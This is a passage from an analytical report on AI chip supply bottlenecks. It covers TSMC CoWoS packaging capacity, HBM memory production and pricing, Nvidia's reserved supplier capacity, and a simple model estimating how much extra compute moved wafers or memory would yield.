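The 97% yield for CoWoS-S is the middle of Epoch AI's range. The 93% yield for CoWoS-L is a guess, since Epoch AI says only that yields are lower, and Rubin's yield could be worse while the product is new. The counts could be off by one or two packages per wafer, and Rubin's size is a pre-release figure. Rubin's interposer is about 20% larger than the B300's, but a wafer holds 25% fewer because larger rectangles leave more unused space at the edge of a round wafer.

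TSMC's advanced packaging capacity was about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 66,000 at the end of 2025, and the midpoint of the forecast for the end of 2026 is 100,000. If every wafer carried H100-sized packages at the first date, B300s at the second and Rubins at the third, these counts imply that monthly output before yield losses would go from 1.09 million packages to 1.06 million and then to 1.2 million. Wafer capacity would have grown by about 156% in two years, but the number of packages by only 10%.

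No real month looks like that, because TSMC also packages smaller chips for other designers and the generations overlap. But a forecaster who multiplied 2026 capacity by the H100's 28 packages per wafer would expect more than twice as many Rubins as the lines could produce. If the forecaster also used the H100's speed, the error in computing power would be smaller than the error in chip count, because each Rubin does far more work than an H100.

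The problem will get worse if packages keep growing. An analyst on TSMC's July call referred to the company's plan for CoWoS packages of 14 times the reticle limit, about 12,000 mm² each. A 300 mm wafer can fit only two or three of them, depending on their shape.

### Panels, Intel and outside packagers

One answer is to replace round wafers with rectangular panels, which waste less area at the edges. TSMC would do this in chip-on-panel-on-substrate (CoPoS). A panel 310 mm square, for illustration, could hold four to six of the 12,000 mm² packages. Asked about very large packages and glass substrates in July, Wei said that CoWoS still accounted for the majority and that TSMC was developing a lower-cost alternative that needed about another year to mature. He was probably referring to CoPoS. On that schedule, customer production would start in mid-2027 at the earliest. Wei named no customers.

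Intel's embedded multi-die interconnect bridge (EMIB) places small silicon bridges in the substrate, so it doesn't need an interposer wafer. SemiAnalysis describes CoWoS-L as TSMC's equivalent. Intel has used EMIB in its own products for years and now offers outside customers a version called EMIB-T, which adds vertical connections through the bridges. When analysts asked in July whether EMIB-T threatened TSMC, TSMC CEO C.C. Wei welcomed it. He said TSMC earns most of its revenue from wafers, so a rival that packages TSMC's dies helps it sell more wafers.

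Wei's welcome is plausible because TSMC can't meet demand, and it means TSMC doesn't object to Intel packaging dies from TSMC's fabs. But nobody on the call named an EMIB-T customer or gave a date for volume production. A designer also can't move a finished CoWoS-L product to Intel without redesigning the package, because the substrate and bridges are different. EMIB capacity therefore belongs in a forecast only once a designer has committed a particular chip to it.

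Contract packagers are further along. The largest are Amkor, an American company that already packages H200s for China, and Taiwan's ASE, which owns Siliconware Precision Industries (SPIL). In 2023, SemiAnalysis pointed out that they had to buy silicon interposers or bridges from a foundry such as UMC, so they depended on someone else for the first step of the process. Their expansion since then has relied heavily on the chip designers:

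- Nvidia's chief financial officer said in November 2025 that the company would work with Amkor and SPIL to expand its US manufacturing over the next four years, according to Reuters' *Amkor shares rally in late trade, to work with Nvidia on packaging* (2025). In July 2026, Amkor (2026) announced a $1.5 billion agreement that includes a prepayment from Nvidia for more US packaging capacity.
- AMD is spending more than $10 billion in Taiwan with ASE, the packaging company Powertech and others, according to a brief summary titled *AMD Commits $10 Billion to Expand Taiwan Packaging*. The money is for fan-out packages with embedded bridges and for panel-based packaging, to support AMD's MI450X accelerators and server processors in the second half of 2026.

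If AMD's schedule holds, ASE and its partners offer the earliest large alternative to TSMC's packaging lines. But the source is weak, and the capacity is for chips that AMD designed with those packagers in mind.

### Reserved capacity

Even if a line could package any designer's chips, one designer may already have bought its output. On 21 October 2026, Nvidia announced agreements with six suppliers. 张's *英伟达与供应链伙伴扩大产能，未来三年基板产能计划提升至2.5倍* describes them in detail.

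| Supplier | Product | Expansion for Nvidia | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBIDEN (Japan) | Substrates | One plant to triple its capacity, with prepayments of several billion dollars | Ramp starts in early 2028 |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics (South Korea) | Substrates | Output from existing lines, then upgrades and a new plant | Immediate, growing to 2028 |
| Unimicron (Taiwan) | Substrates | New capacity under a reservation agreement | Second quarter of 2027, full by mid-2028 |
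| Amkor (in South Korea) | Advanced packaging | Interposer wafer capacity up by more than 300% | End of 2028 |
| KYEC (Taiwan) | Testing | $1.1 billion prepayment for a US site | Volume production in April 2027 |
| SPIL (Taiwan) | Optical engines for networking | Fifteenfold increase, then doubling again | Mid-2027, then end of 2028 |

Only the Amkor deal adds capacity for joining dies to memory. The other deals cover the surrounding steps, which can also delay a chip. Larger packages need larger substrates, and Wei said in July that testers were in short supply because some customers' newer products need more of them. Nvidia wants 2.5 times its current substrate capacity within three years. Apart from Samsung's existing lines, none of this capacity arrives before 2027, so it doesn't ease the shortage Wei described.

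These agreements make capacity more fungible across Nvidia's own chip generations and less fungible between Nvidia and its rivals. Nvidia can use Amkor's new lines for its current generation or the next one, depending on demand. If its next chip is three months late, it can package more Rubins in the meantime. A rival with finished dies and nowhere to package them can't use the slots unless Nvidia gives them up, and it can't simply outbid Nvidia because Nvidia has already paid the supplier.

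Some of the reserved capacity wouldn't exist without the prepayments, so not all of it is lost to other designers. IBIDEN's tripled plant mostly adds to the world's supply, but any capacity that Samsung's existing lines use for Nvidia is unavailable to other customers. In November, Nvidia announced that Kinsus, another Taiwanese substrate maker, would expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times, with the new capacity due in the third quarter of 2028.

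AMD is doing the same thing on a smaller scale (Wang, 2026, *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints*). Smaller designers without billions to prepay depend more on what TSMC chooses to give them. In September, supply-chain sources said that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced wafers and packaging, but that TSMC was adjusting its allocation as orders changed and had given Amazon's chip unit more N3 capacity (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

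A forecast that adds up the world's packaging capacity and divides it among designers by demand will therefore be wrong about who gets the chips, and may be too high in total. If one designer is short of HBM while another is short of packaging, the first can have idle reserved packaging lines that the second can't use.

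## Can memory capacity move between ordinary DRAM and successive generations of HBM?

Chip designers can't use spare packaging lines without HBM, which has had almost no spare supply since late 2025. The three main HBM makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, also make most of the ordinary DRAM in computers, phones and servers. Both products use the same kind of wafer and much of the same equipment, so these companies can convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. But the conversion requires extra tools, and a wafer of HBM yields only about a third as many bits as a wafer of ordinary DRAM.

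### How memory makers build HBM

Every DRAM die in an HBM stack, except the top one, has thousands of tiny metal-filled holes running through it, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), which carry power and signals to the dies above. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes how manufacturers add them. Manufacturers etch the holes into the wafer, fill them with metal, attach the wafer to a temporary carrier and grind its back until the metal shows. Then they put solder bumps on both sides, cut up the wafer and stack eight or twelve dies on a base die, which connects the stack to the processor. SK Hynix melts all the solder joints in a stack at once, while Samsung and Micron press each layer into place with heat, which takes longer.

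Both products therefore use mostly the same equipment to make the memory cells. To convert an ordinary DRAM line, a maker adds etching, plating, grinding and carrier-bonding tools for the TSVs, and more capacity for bumps. Patel and colleagues call the TSV tools the main bottleneck in conversion, and the industry now quotes HBM capacity in TSV wafers for this reason. A maker with idle TSV tools can switch wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM fairly easily, but otherwise it has to order and install the tools first.

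Taller stacks are harder to make. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, about 92% of eight-high stacks work and about 89% of twelve-high ones. Real losses are larger, because small misalignments that do no harm in a short stack can add up in a tall one. Bonding machines also can't always be moved from one HBM product to another. In April 2025 Hanmi, which supplied most of SK Hynix's bonders, withdrew its service engineers in a dispute over orders. SK Hynix had also bought bonders from a rival, ASMPT, but according to Patel and colleagues they did not work for its twelve-high HBM3E.

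### Moving from HBM3E to HBM4

HBM4 has a wider interface than HBM3E, with 2,048 data connections per stack, and each connection runs faster. Naji, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair, puts bandwidth at 1.2–1.3 terabytes per second (TB/s) for an HBM3E stack and more than 2 TB/s for HBM4. At 11 gigabits per second (Gb/s) per connection, an HBM4 stack would reach about 2.8 TB/s (2,048 × 11 ÷ 8 bits per byte).

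Memory makers used to produce HBM base dies on their own DRAM lines, but for HBM4, SK Hynix buys them from TSMC and Samsung makes them in its own logic fabs. Micron will move to TSMC for HBM4E, according to unofficial notes on a May talk by the company, published by Must Charts (2026). A personal blog post, Borecraft's *Micron is letting TSMC build custom base dies for HBM4E*, mentions custom versions on nodes as advanced as 3 nm. If customers order many 3 nm base dies, these will compete with accelerators for already scarce N3 wafers.

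Most of the other equipment carries over from HBM3E, partly because the standards body JEDEC raised the height limit from 720 to 775 micrometres. Twelve layers nearly filled the old limit, and memory makers considered hybrid bonding, which joins the dies without solder bumps and would have needed new machines. The higher limit allowed them to keep using bumps.

SK Hynix has switched quickly from HBM3E to HBM4. It began volume production of HBM4 in the third quarter of 2026 and expects HBM4 to pass HBM3E in both shipments and revenue in the fourth, according to 董 (2026), *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, a report on the company's October earnings call. Micron said its HBM4 output was growing about twice as fast as its twelve-high HBM3E output had, according to a June research note from S&P Global (2026). SK Hynix is also adding HBM4 lines at M15X, a new fab in Cheongju, so some of the crossover comes from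 new capacity rather than converted HBM3E lines.

### Qualification and speed

Before a memory maker can sell HBM for a chip, the chip's designer tests whether the stacks work reliably with that chip at the required speed. Spending more money doesn't shorten this testing much. SK Hynix finished delivering HBM4E samples in the second quarter of 2026, for products due in 2027, so a maker starting on a new generation today would probably need more than a year to sell it in volume.

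Nvidia certified all three makers for Rubin's HBM4 in June, according to TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*, which cites early supply-chain estimates that gave SK Hynix 60–70% of the orders and Samsung 20–30%. TechSoda concludes that certification now matters more than production capacity. Certification explains which maker gets the orders better than it explains the shortage, since SK Hynix still said in October, with all three certified, that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply. The shares may have shifted since June. The investment bank Bernstein estimated that Samsung's HBM revenue overtook SK Hynix's in the third quarter, according to 권 and 박 (2026), *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*.

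Speed requirements reduce the supply further, because only some stacks can run fast enough. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March that Nvidia was aiming for about 11 Gb/s per connection, that the makers were struggling to reach this speed at acceptable yields, and that Micron was behind the other two. In June, Wccftech attributed the trouble to the quality of base dies from Micron and SK Hynix.

Nvidia eventually lowered the requirement. It had promised 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth for each Rubin chip, but in September it changed the figure on its product pages to 19.2 TB/s without an announcement, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026). Across Rubin's eight stacks, that is about 9.4 Gb/s per connection. The memory capacity did not change. Nvidia has not explained the cut, but a lower speed would let it accept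 stacks it would otherwise have rejected, and so build more chips from the same memory output. A forecast that counts only gigabytes of HBM would miss both the chips lost to the tighter requirement and the performance lost to the looser one.

### The HBM trade ratio

The HBM trade ratio is how many times as much wafer capacity a bit of HBM uses as a bit of ordinary DRAM. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues put it at roughly three, rising to nearly four as the industry moved to HBM4 and higher again with HBM4E in 2027. Micron says the ratio is more than three and increases with each generation.

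Much of this comes from the lower bit density of HBM dies. Patel and colleagues compared two SK Hynix products and found that ordinary DDR4 memory held 85% more bits per square millimetre than HBM3, largely because TSVs take up space. If that difference is typical, it accounts for a factor of 1.85. To reach a ratio of three, lower yields would have to account for the remaining factor of about 1.6, which means HBM's yield would be only about 60% of ordinary DRAM's.

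TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) suggests a slightly lower ratio. It estimates that HBM will take 22% of the three makers' DRAM wafers by the end of 2026 but supply only 9% of the bits. The other 78% of wafers supply 91% of the bits, so an ordinary wafer yields about 2.9 times as many bits as an HBM wafer. The same calculation gives 2.5 for 2025 and 2.9 for 2027, so the ratio does not jump towards four. It is probably lower because TrendForce's ordinary DRAM includes older products that store fewer bits per wafer, whereas Micron and SemiAnalysis probably compare HBM with modern DRAM. Converting an older product line to HBM, if that is possible, would therefore lose fewer bits per wafer than the headline ratio implies.

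The ratio matters most when judging whether weak sales of phones and PCs could end the HBM shortage. Chiam and colleagues estimated that a 25% fall in consumer device shipments in 2026 would free about 27,690 million gigabits of DRAM, equal to 7% of all DRAM demand and nearly 80% of HBM demand. But those are bits of ordinary DRAM, and the same wafers would make far fewer bits of HBM.

| Cut in consumer shipments | Ordinary DRAM freed (million gigabits) | Share of 2026 HBM demand, if converted at 3 to 1 | If converted at 4 to 1 |
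|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11,076 | 11% | 8% |
| 25% | 27,690 | 26% | 20% |
| 50% | 55,390 | 53% | 40% |

The last two columns divide the freed bits by the trade ratio and compare the result with HBM demand, which Chiam and colleagues' percentages imply is about 35,000 million gigabits. That is about 9% of all DRAM demand, and TrendForce estimates that HBM has the same share of DRAM bit supply. The 4-to-1 column is probably the better guide to additional supply because HBM4 is replacing HBM3E during 2026.

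Even these figures are upper limits. The makers would need enough TSV and stacking tools to process the extra wafers, and Chiam and colleagues believed the makers had already planned for consumer shipments to fall by 10–15%. If so, a 25% fall would free only about half as much capacity beyond what was already planned as the table shows. Chiam and colleagues also expected growth in server demand for ordinary DRAM to more than offset the weakness in phones and PCs over the next two years.

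### Prices that favour ordinary DRAM

A memory maker that gets three times as many ordinary DRAM bits as HBM bits from a wafer has to sell HBM at three times the price per bit to earn the same revenue. HBM's extra processing raises the break-even price further, and so does each increase in the trade ratio. For several years HBM sold for well above the break-even price, which gave makers a good reason to convert lines to it, but that was no longer true by early 2026.

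The reversal came from the timing of contracts. Nvidia began negotiating its 2026 supply of HBM3E in May 2025, when buyers had the stronger position, and got lower prices than in 2025, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. Server companies then started buying far more ordinary DRAM. Its contract prices rose by 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026 and were forecast to rise by another 58–63% in the second, according to TrendForce surveys reported by Tom's Hardware. Together, those increases would roughly triple the price in six months. HBM prices could not rise as quickly because most are fixed for a year at a time.

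TrendForce estimates that since the first quarter of 2026, a wafer of HBM has earned less revenue and less profit than a wafer of DDR5 server memory. Chiam and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in March and expected that designers would have to offer more than the contracted price for extra HBM.

Yet TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) found that the makers were still moving capacity towards HBM and server memory that spring. They had already promised most of their HBM; Micron, for example, had allocated all its 2026 HBM by the end of 2025. They also had reason to protect their position with Nvidia and to expect better terms in the next round of contracts. So the price gap probably had little effect on HBM already ordered. It mattered more for additional orders, because a designer who wanted another 10% would be bidding against server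 companies for the same wafers.

The profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM may be closing. In June, TrendForce expected HBM contract prices to rise in 2027 to several times their 2026 level. SK Hynix said in October that it had settled next year's HBM volumes and prices with its main customers, and that it expected the gap to narrow considerably. But annual contracts delay the incentive to move capacity to HBM. A shortage that begins in the spring may not affect HBM prices until the following January, and any wafers then moved to HBM would take several more months to become finished stacks.

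### Chips with less memory

Designers can also respond to a shortage by using less memory in each chip, so the same supply is enough for more chips. This also cuts their largest component cost.

Nvidia cut ordinary memory first. In June 2026 it halved the amount attached to the processors that run alongside Rubin, because its suppliers' early plans for 2027 did not give it enough. According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration* (2026), the company chose to ship more modules with less memory in each.

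Nvidia then considered a similar change to Rubin Ultra, its accelerator due in the second half of 2027. It had announced the chip with 1 terabyte of HBM4E in 16 stacks, but by June TrendForce was expecting 384 GB. In August The Information reported that Nvidia had tested at least three versions in recent weeks, some with less memory than announced, partly because it might not be able to get enough. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*, some versions had only 192 or 256 GB, less than the 288 GB in the ordinary Rubin.

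TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) lists the four options Nvidia was evaluating. The capacities in the table assume eight stacks per chip, with 3 GB per die for HBM4 and 4 GB for HBM4E, which matches the reported sizes.

| Option for Rubin Ultra | Memory per chip | Chips from 96,000 DRAM dies | Base dies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve-high HBM4E | 384 GB | 1,000 | 8,000 |
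| Twelve-high HBM4 | 288 GB | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Eight-high HBM4E | 256 GB | 1,500 | 12,000 |
| Eight-high HBM4 | 192 GB | 1,500 | 12,000 |

Shorter stacks let Nvidia make 50% more chips from the same number of DRAM dies. Each chip has less memory capacity but keeps all its data connections, so it doesn't necessarily lose bandwidth. TrendForce says Nvidia cares more about speed than about shipping more units of this chip. HBM4E would run at 14–16 Gb/s if it passes validation in time, compared with 11–12 Gb/s for an improved HBM4. Removing four layers would therefore serve Nvidia's priorities better than falling back to HBM4.

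Nvidia appears to have taken the second course. Wang (2026) reported on 8 September, in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, that the company was moving from twelve layers to eight. SK Hynix did not name Nvidia on its October call, but said that customers were lowering their stacks to build more accelerators from a limited supply. Its production plans already allowed for a change from twelve-high HBM4 to eight-high HBM4E. That change would cut a chip's memory by only 11%, from 288 GB to 256 GB, because each HBM4E die holds more.

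The extra chips need 50% more base dies and more stacking work, as SK Hynix pointed out, and 50% more logic wafers and packaging slots. Nvidia can therefore use shorter stacks to make many more chips only if TSMC and the other packagers expand as planned. Each chip also has less memory with shorter stacks. A language model's parameters and a record of the conversation so far have to stay in memory while the model runs, so operators of large models may need more chips to hold the same model.

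Some designs avoid HBM altogether. In September 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a chip for the stage in which a model reads its prompt. This stage needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory bandwidth (Patel, Nishball and Chen 2025, *Another Giant Leap*), so the chip uses 128 GB of GDDR7, the memory in gaming graphics cards. GDDR7 doesn't need stacking or an interposer, but it is still made from DRAM wafers. Nvidia's Groq 3 chips instead keep their working data in 500 megabytes of memory on the processor itself, so holding a model with a terabyte of parameters would take about 2,000 chips. Keeping data on the processor shifts demand from memory fabs to logic fabs, which helps only if logic capacity is easier to get.

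### New fabs and the outlook for 2027

The three makers can't add much DRAM capacity of any kind before 2027. SK Hynix's M15X will reach full capacity by the end of 2026, earlier than IFP expected for the company's new HBM fabs, unless IFP was counting other sites. The next large addition is SK Hynix's first fab at Yongin, south of Seoul, which the company plans to ramp up in 2027. It is building the shells of its later fabs early, but will open the cleanrooms in phases and install tools as demand requires. This is a sensible hedge against a glut, and it shortens the wait for new capacity if demand holds. Micron brought forward the first wafers from its new Idaho fab to mid-2027, according to MarketBeat (2025). TrendForce did not expect a meaningful expansion across the industry before late 2027.

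TrendForce forecast in August that HBM bit shipments would grow 50–60% in 2027, which it says is still too little to meet demand. Growth of 55% on 2026's roughly 35,000 million gigabits would add about 19,000 million gigabits. At a trade ratio of 4 to 1, making them would take wafer capacity that could otherwise make 77,000 million gigabits of ordinary DRAM, or about a fifth of all DRAM demand in 2026. SK Hynix expects the whole industry to supply only about 25% more DRAM bits in 2027, so the capacity for HBM's growth has to come largely from other products.

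TrendForce's June and August forecasts imply different rates of HBM growth in 2027. In June it expected HBM's share of DRAM bits to rise from 9% in 2026 to 13% in 2027. With total DRAM bit supply growing by 25%, HBM bits would have to grow by about 80% to reach that share. The 55% growth it forecast in August would give a share of about 11%. TrendForce may have lowered its forecast as Nvidia considered smaller configurations, or it may have changed what it counts. A forecaster using the June shares would estimate about 16% more HBM in 2027 than one using the August growth rate.

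In October 2025, SK Hynix expected HBM to stay short through 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). In October 2026, it said the memory shortage would last through 2030 and that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029. SK Hynix benefits if customers believe this, since they then sign longer contracts at higher prices, but signed agreements also support the claim. Fourteen customers have signed long-term agreements, usually for five years and with deposits, that cover more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. The remaining volume to 2029 includes orders still under negotiation, so chip designers can still compete for some of it.

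## How much extra compute does moved capacity produce?

Like the DRAM saved by shorter memory stacks, both wafers taken from phone chips and DRAM lines converted to HBM add compute only if the designer can match them with the other inputs. A small model gives an estimate of how much they add.

### A model with fixed proportions

Each chip design requires a set amount of each input per chip. Under the formulas in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, one accelerator uses 1 ÷ (D × y × p) logic wafers, 1 ÷ (K × p) CoWoS wafers and h ÷ p gigabytes of HBM. As in the earlier output formula, D is the number of accelerators per logic wafer, K is the number of packages per CoWoS wafer, h is the gigabytes of HBM per chip, and y and p are the die and packaging yields. All three amounts depend on p because a failed package also wastes its dies and memory.

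A designer with several products has to choose how many of each to make. Let x_j be the number of chips of type j, v_j the compute of each one, a_ij the amount of input i that each one uses, and S_i the supply of input i. The designer then solves:

maximise Σ_j v_j x_j, subject to Σ_j a_ij x_j ≤ S_i for every input i

If a designer's best mix of chips leaves some of an input unused, more of that input adds no compute, even if the factory switches over smoothly.

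More of a binding input does add compute. Economists call the gain from one more unit its shadow price, written λ_i. For every chip type in the best mix, the shadow prices of its inputs add up to its compute:

v_j = Σ_i λ_i a_ij

With one product and one binding input, this reduces to λ = v ÷ a, the compute that one unit of that input yields. With several products the shadow price can be much lower, because using an extra unit of one input may require taking other inputs away from another chip.

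The model assumes that designers want as much compute as possible. In practice they want profit, and they sometimes build a slower chip because a customer or an export rule requires it.

### Compute per wafer and per gigabyte

The table applies Epoch AI's formulas to three Nvidia chips, using the packages per wafer and packaging yields assumed earlier (97% for the H200, 93% for the other two). A wafer has room for 60 dies, which is 60 H200s or 30 of either two-die chip. The die yield is 60% for all three chips, the central value in Epoch AI's cost estimate for the B200 (range 40–70%). Compute is in petaFLOP/s of dense 8-bit arithmetic.

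| Chip | Good chips per logic wafer | Compute per logic wafer | Compute per CoWoS wafer | Compute per 1,000 GB of HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 35 | 70 | 54 | 14 |
| B300 | 17 | 84 | 74 | 16 |
| Rubin | 17 | 293 | 195 | 57 |

Rubin provides about 3.5 times as much compute as the B300 per logic wafer and per gigabyte of HBM. Its advantage per CoWoS wafer is smaller, about 2.6 times, because its package is larger. If the HBM trade ratio (the wafer capacity needed per gigabyte of HBM, relative to ordinary DRAM) rises from three to four with HBM4, Rubin's advantage per unit of DRAM wafer capacity is also about 2.6 times.

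Much of this lead depends on the number format. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) explains that Nvidia doubled the width of Rubin's arithmetic units only for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, so Rubin's 16-bit speed is 1.6 times Blackwell's. In 16-bit arithmetic, its lead per CoWoS wafer falls to about 1.2 times. The chips might rank differently again for serving AI agents, since Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for that work grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

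The B300 beats the H200 on all three inputs, though by much less, between 17% and 37%. If the inputs were interchangeable, a designer maximising compute would therefore never choose the H200. But CoWoS-S and CoWoS-L weren't interchangeable in mid-2025, when CoWoS-S output piled up while CoWoS-L was tight. In the model, they then become separate supplies, so the H200 is a sensible use for CoWoS-S slots that can't make Blackwells.

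### The best mix when each input runs short

Suppose a designer has 18,000 N3 wafers and 24,000 N5 wafers a month. Rubin needs N3 and the B300 needs N5, but both can draw on the same packaging and memory. This assumes memory makers can switch production between the two chips' HBM generations. All the supply figures are invented. N3 wafers run out in every row, and the first column names the other input that runs out.

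| Short besides N3 wafers | Rubins | B300s | Total (million H100-equivalents) | Gain from one more N3 wafer | One more N5 wafer | One more CoWoS wafer | 1,000 GB more HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 wafers | 301,000 | 402,000 | 3.6 | 293 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Packaging (40,000 wafers) | 301,000 | 193,000 | 3.1 | 181 | 0 | 74 | 0 |
| HBM (150 million GB) | 301,000 | 183,000 | 3.1 | 209 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

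The gains are in petaFLOP/s. In every row, the designer makes as many Rubins as the N3 wafers allow and uses the remaining capacity for B300s. When packaging is short, about 12,000 N5 wafers go unused, so an extra N5 wafer adds no compute. An extra CoWoS wafer adds only 74 petaFLOP/s because the N3 wafers have run out and it goes to B300s.

An extra N3 wafer is still valuable in that row, but less than the first table suggests. It yields about 17 Rubins, which together need 1.5 CoWoS wafers. The designer has to take those wafers from B300s, losing 112 petaFLOP/s, so the net gain is 181 petaFLOP/s. A forecast that counts the full 293 petaFLOP/s for each new N3 wafer would overstate the gain by about 60%.

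Converting N5 capacity to N3 can greatly increase 8-bit compute but adds little 16-bit compute. At the earlier illustrative rate, in which 10,000 N5 wafers become 7,000 N3 wafers, each N5 wafer's worth of capacity produces 84 petaFLOP/s of 8-bit compute if it stays on N5 and makes B300s, or 205 if it is converted to make Rubins, assuming plentiful packaging and memory. The conversion would increase 8-bit compute as long as 10,000 N5 wafers became more than about 2,900 N3 wafers. For 16-bit compute, the break-even point is about 6,250, so a yield of 7,000 produces only a small gain.

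When packaging is short, conversion can use the idle wafers. The designer could convert about 12,400 N5 wafers and fill all 40,000 CoWoS wafers with Rubins. This would raise output by 25%, from 3.1 million to 3.9 million H100-equivalents, without more packaging, but only after the several quarters that conversion takes.

Designers can also change which inputs a chip needs. According to SemiAnalysis, Rubin CPX, the prompt-processing chip with gaming memory, reaches 20 petaFLOP/s in dense 4-bit arithmetic with one die, while an ordinary Rubin reaches 35 with two. CPX therefore gets slightly more 4-bit compute from each N3 die and needs neither HBM nor an interposer, which would make it a good use for N3 wafers that lack matching memory or packaging. But N3 wafers were also scarce in 2026. Chu and colleagues reported in February that Nvidia was also exploring versions with HBM, because rising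 DRAM prices had reduced the cost advantage of gaming memory.

### What a quarter of the phone wafers would produce

The phone-wafer estimate by Chiam and colleagues provides a check on these figures. They estimated that moving a quarter of the N3 wafers they expected phones to use in 2026, or about 109,000 wafers, would allow 0.7 million extra Rubins. That is 6.4 per wafer, far below the 30 that fit on a wafer and the 17 in the table above. Their figure for moving 5%, about 0.1 million, is rounded too coarsely for the same check.

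Low yields alone can't explain the difference. Even at the lowest yields in Epoch AI's ranges for Blackwell (40% of dies and 65% of packages working), a wafer would produce about eight Rubins. The estimate must include something besides the accelerator's own dies.

The most likely candidate is the rest of the server rack. According to Chu and colleagues, a Rubin rack has 72 accelerators, 36 Vera processors and 36 switch chips that connect the accelerators. Vera's main die is about as large as a lithography machine can print, and Chiam and colleagues list both Vera and the switch chip among the users of N3. If the switch die is as large as Vera's, the two kinds of chip together add one large N3 die per Rubin, on top of its own two.

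| Assumption | Rubins per N3 wafer |
|---|---|
| Two dies per Rubin, no losses | 30 |
| Two dies, 60% die yield and 93% packaging yield | 17 |
| Two dies, 40% die yield and 65% packaging yield | 8 |
| Three dies, 60% die yield and 93% packaging yield | 11 |
| Three dies, 40% die yield and 65% packaging yield | 6 |
| Chiam and colleagues' estimate | 6.4 |

The extra die accounts for about half of the gap at ordinary yields. The rest could come from poor early yields or from the smaller N3 chips in the system, including Vera's memory and input/output dies, the switches that link racks and the signal processors in optical cables. The accelerator's own input/output dies probably don't add to the N3 total, since TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin GPU, Vera CPU rumors* puts them on an N5 process. Chiam and colleagues don't explain in their text how they converted wafers into accelerators.

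An estimate by SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel supports the idea that the figure covers whole systems. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, he said that a gigawatt of Rubin capacity needs about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 N5 wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers. Each Rubin draws up to 2.3 kilowatts, plus its share of the power for processors, networking and cooling. If the total is 2.5–3.3 kilowatts, a gigawatt runs 300,000–400,000 Rubins, or five to seven per N3 wafer. This agrees with the phone-wafer estimate, but both come from SemiAnalysis and may rest on the same model.

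Google's TPU v7 complicates the explanation. Chiam and colleagues estimate that the same 109,000 wafers would be enough for about 1.5 million TPUs, or 14 per wafer. If the chip's two dies together are about the size of one H100 die, ordinary yields would give about 35 per wafer. This shortfall is a factor of 2.5, almost the same as Rubin's 2.6, although TPU systems don't use Nvidia's processors or switches. Google's supporting chips may take up a similar share of N3, or SemiAnalysis may have applied a general allowance to both. The match could also be a coincidence, because the TPU's size is a guess by outsiders.

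A forecaster who converts wafers using only die geometry and yield would expect 1.8 million extra Rubins from the phone wafers, not 0.7 million. The per-wafer compute figures in the earlier tables probably need a similar discount. The comparison between Blackwell and Rubin is more reliable because Blackwell systems also need processors and switches.

The 0.7 million Rubins would be worth about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in 8-bit arithmetic, or roughly 40% of the roughly 15 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide when it launched its chip sales explorer. The TPUs would be worth only about 3.5 million and would need more HBM, so the extra compute from moved wafers depends heavily on who gets them.

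At the yields above, 0.7 million Rubins would also need about 63,000 CoWoS wafers, roughly 6% of a year's output at 2026 capacity, and about 5% of the year's HBM. If neither is spare, the gain depends on what else the designer can give up:

- If HBM is short and the makers can supply HBM4 in place of HBM3E, each new Rubin displaces one B300, because both have 288 GB. The net gain is 4.4 million H100-equivalents.
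- If packaging is short and TSMC can switch the lines, the new Rubins displace about 930,000 B300s, because Rubin packages are larger. The net gain is 3.8 million.
- If the designer can't redirect either one in time, the wafers become finished dies in storage and the gain is zero until more packaging or memory arrives.

A slump in phone sales would free memory as well as wafers. The 25% cut in consumer shipments considered earlier would free about 27,690 million gigabits of DRAM. The extra Rubins would need the equivalent of about 7,000 million for their HBM, at a trade ratio of four, plus 2,000–4,000 million for the memory attached to their processors. The freed DRAM would cover this more than twice over if memory makers had the extra tools to turn it into HBM and hadn't already planned for weaker sales. But the slump would free almost no CoWoS capacity, because phone processors use simpler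 packaging, so packaging would probably limit how much compute the phone wafers add.

### How the bottleneck moved from 2024 to 2026

Packaging was the tightest input in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four big designers used nearly all CoWoS capacity, by Epoch AI's estimates. HBM became the tightest input during 2025, as the designers' share of HBM supply rose from about two thirds to nearly all and their share of CoWoS capacity fell.

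The yearly totals are better evidence for this shift than any single quarter's figures. Epoch AI warns that its packaging estimate for early 2025 is fragile because many of its simulations show the designers using more capacity than existed. Its HBM figure for late 2025 depends on assumptions about when Nvidia bought the parts it held at the end of the year.

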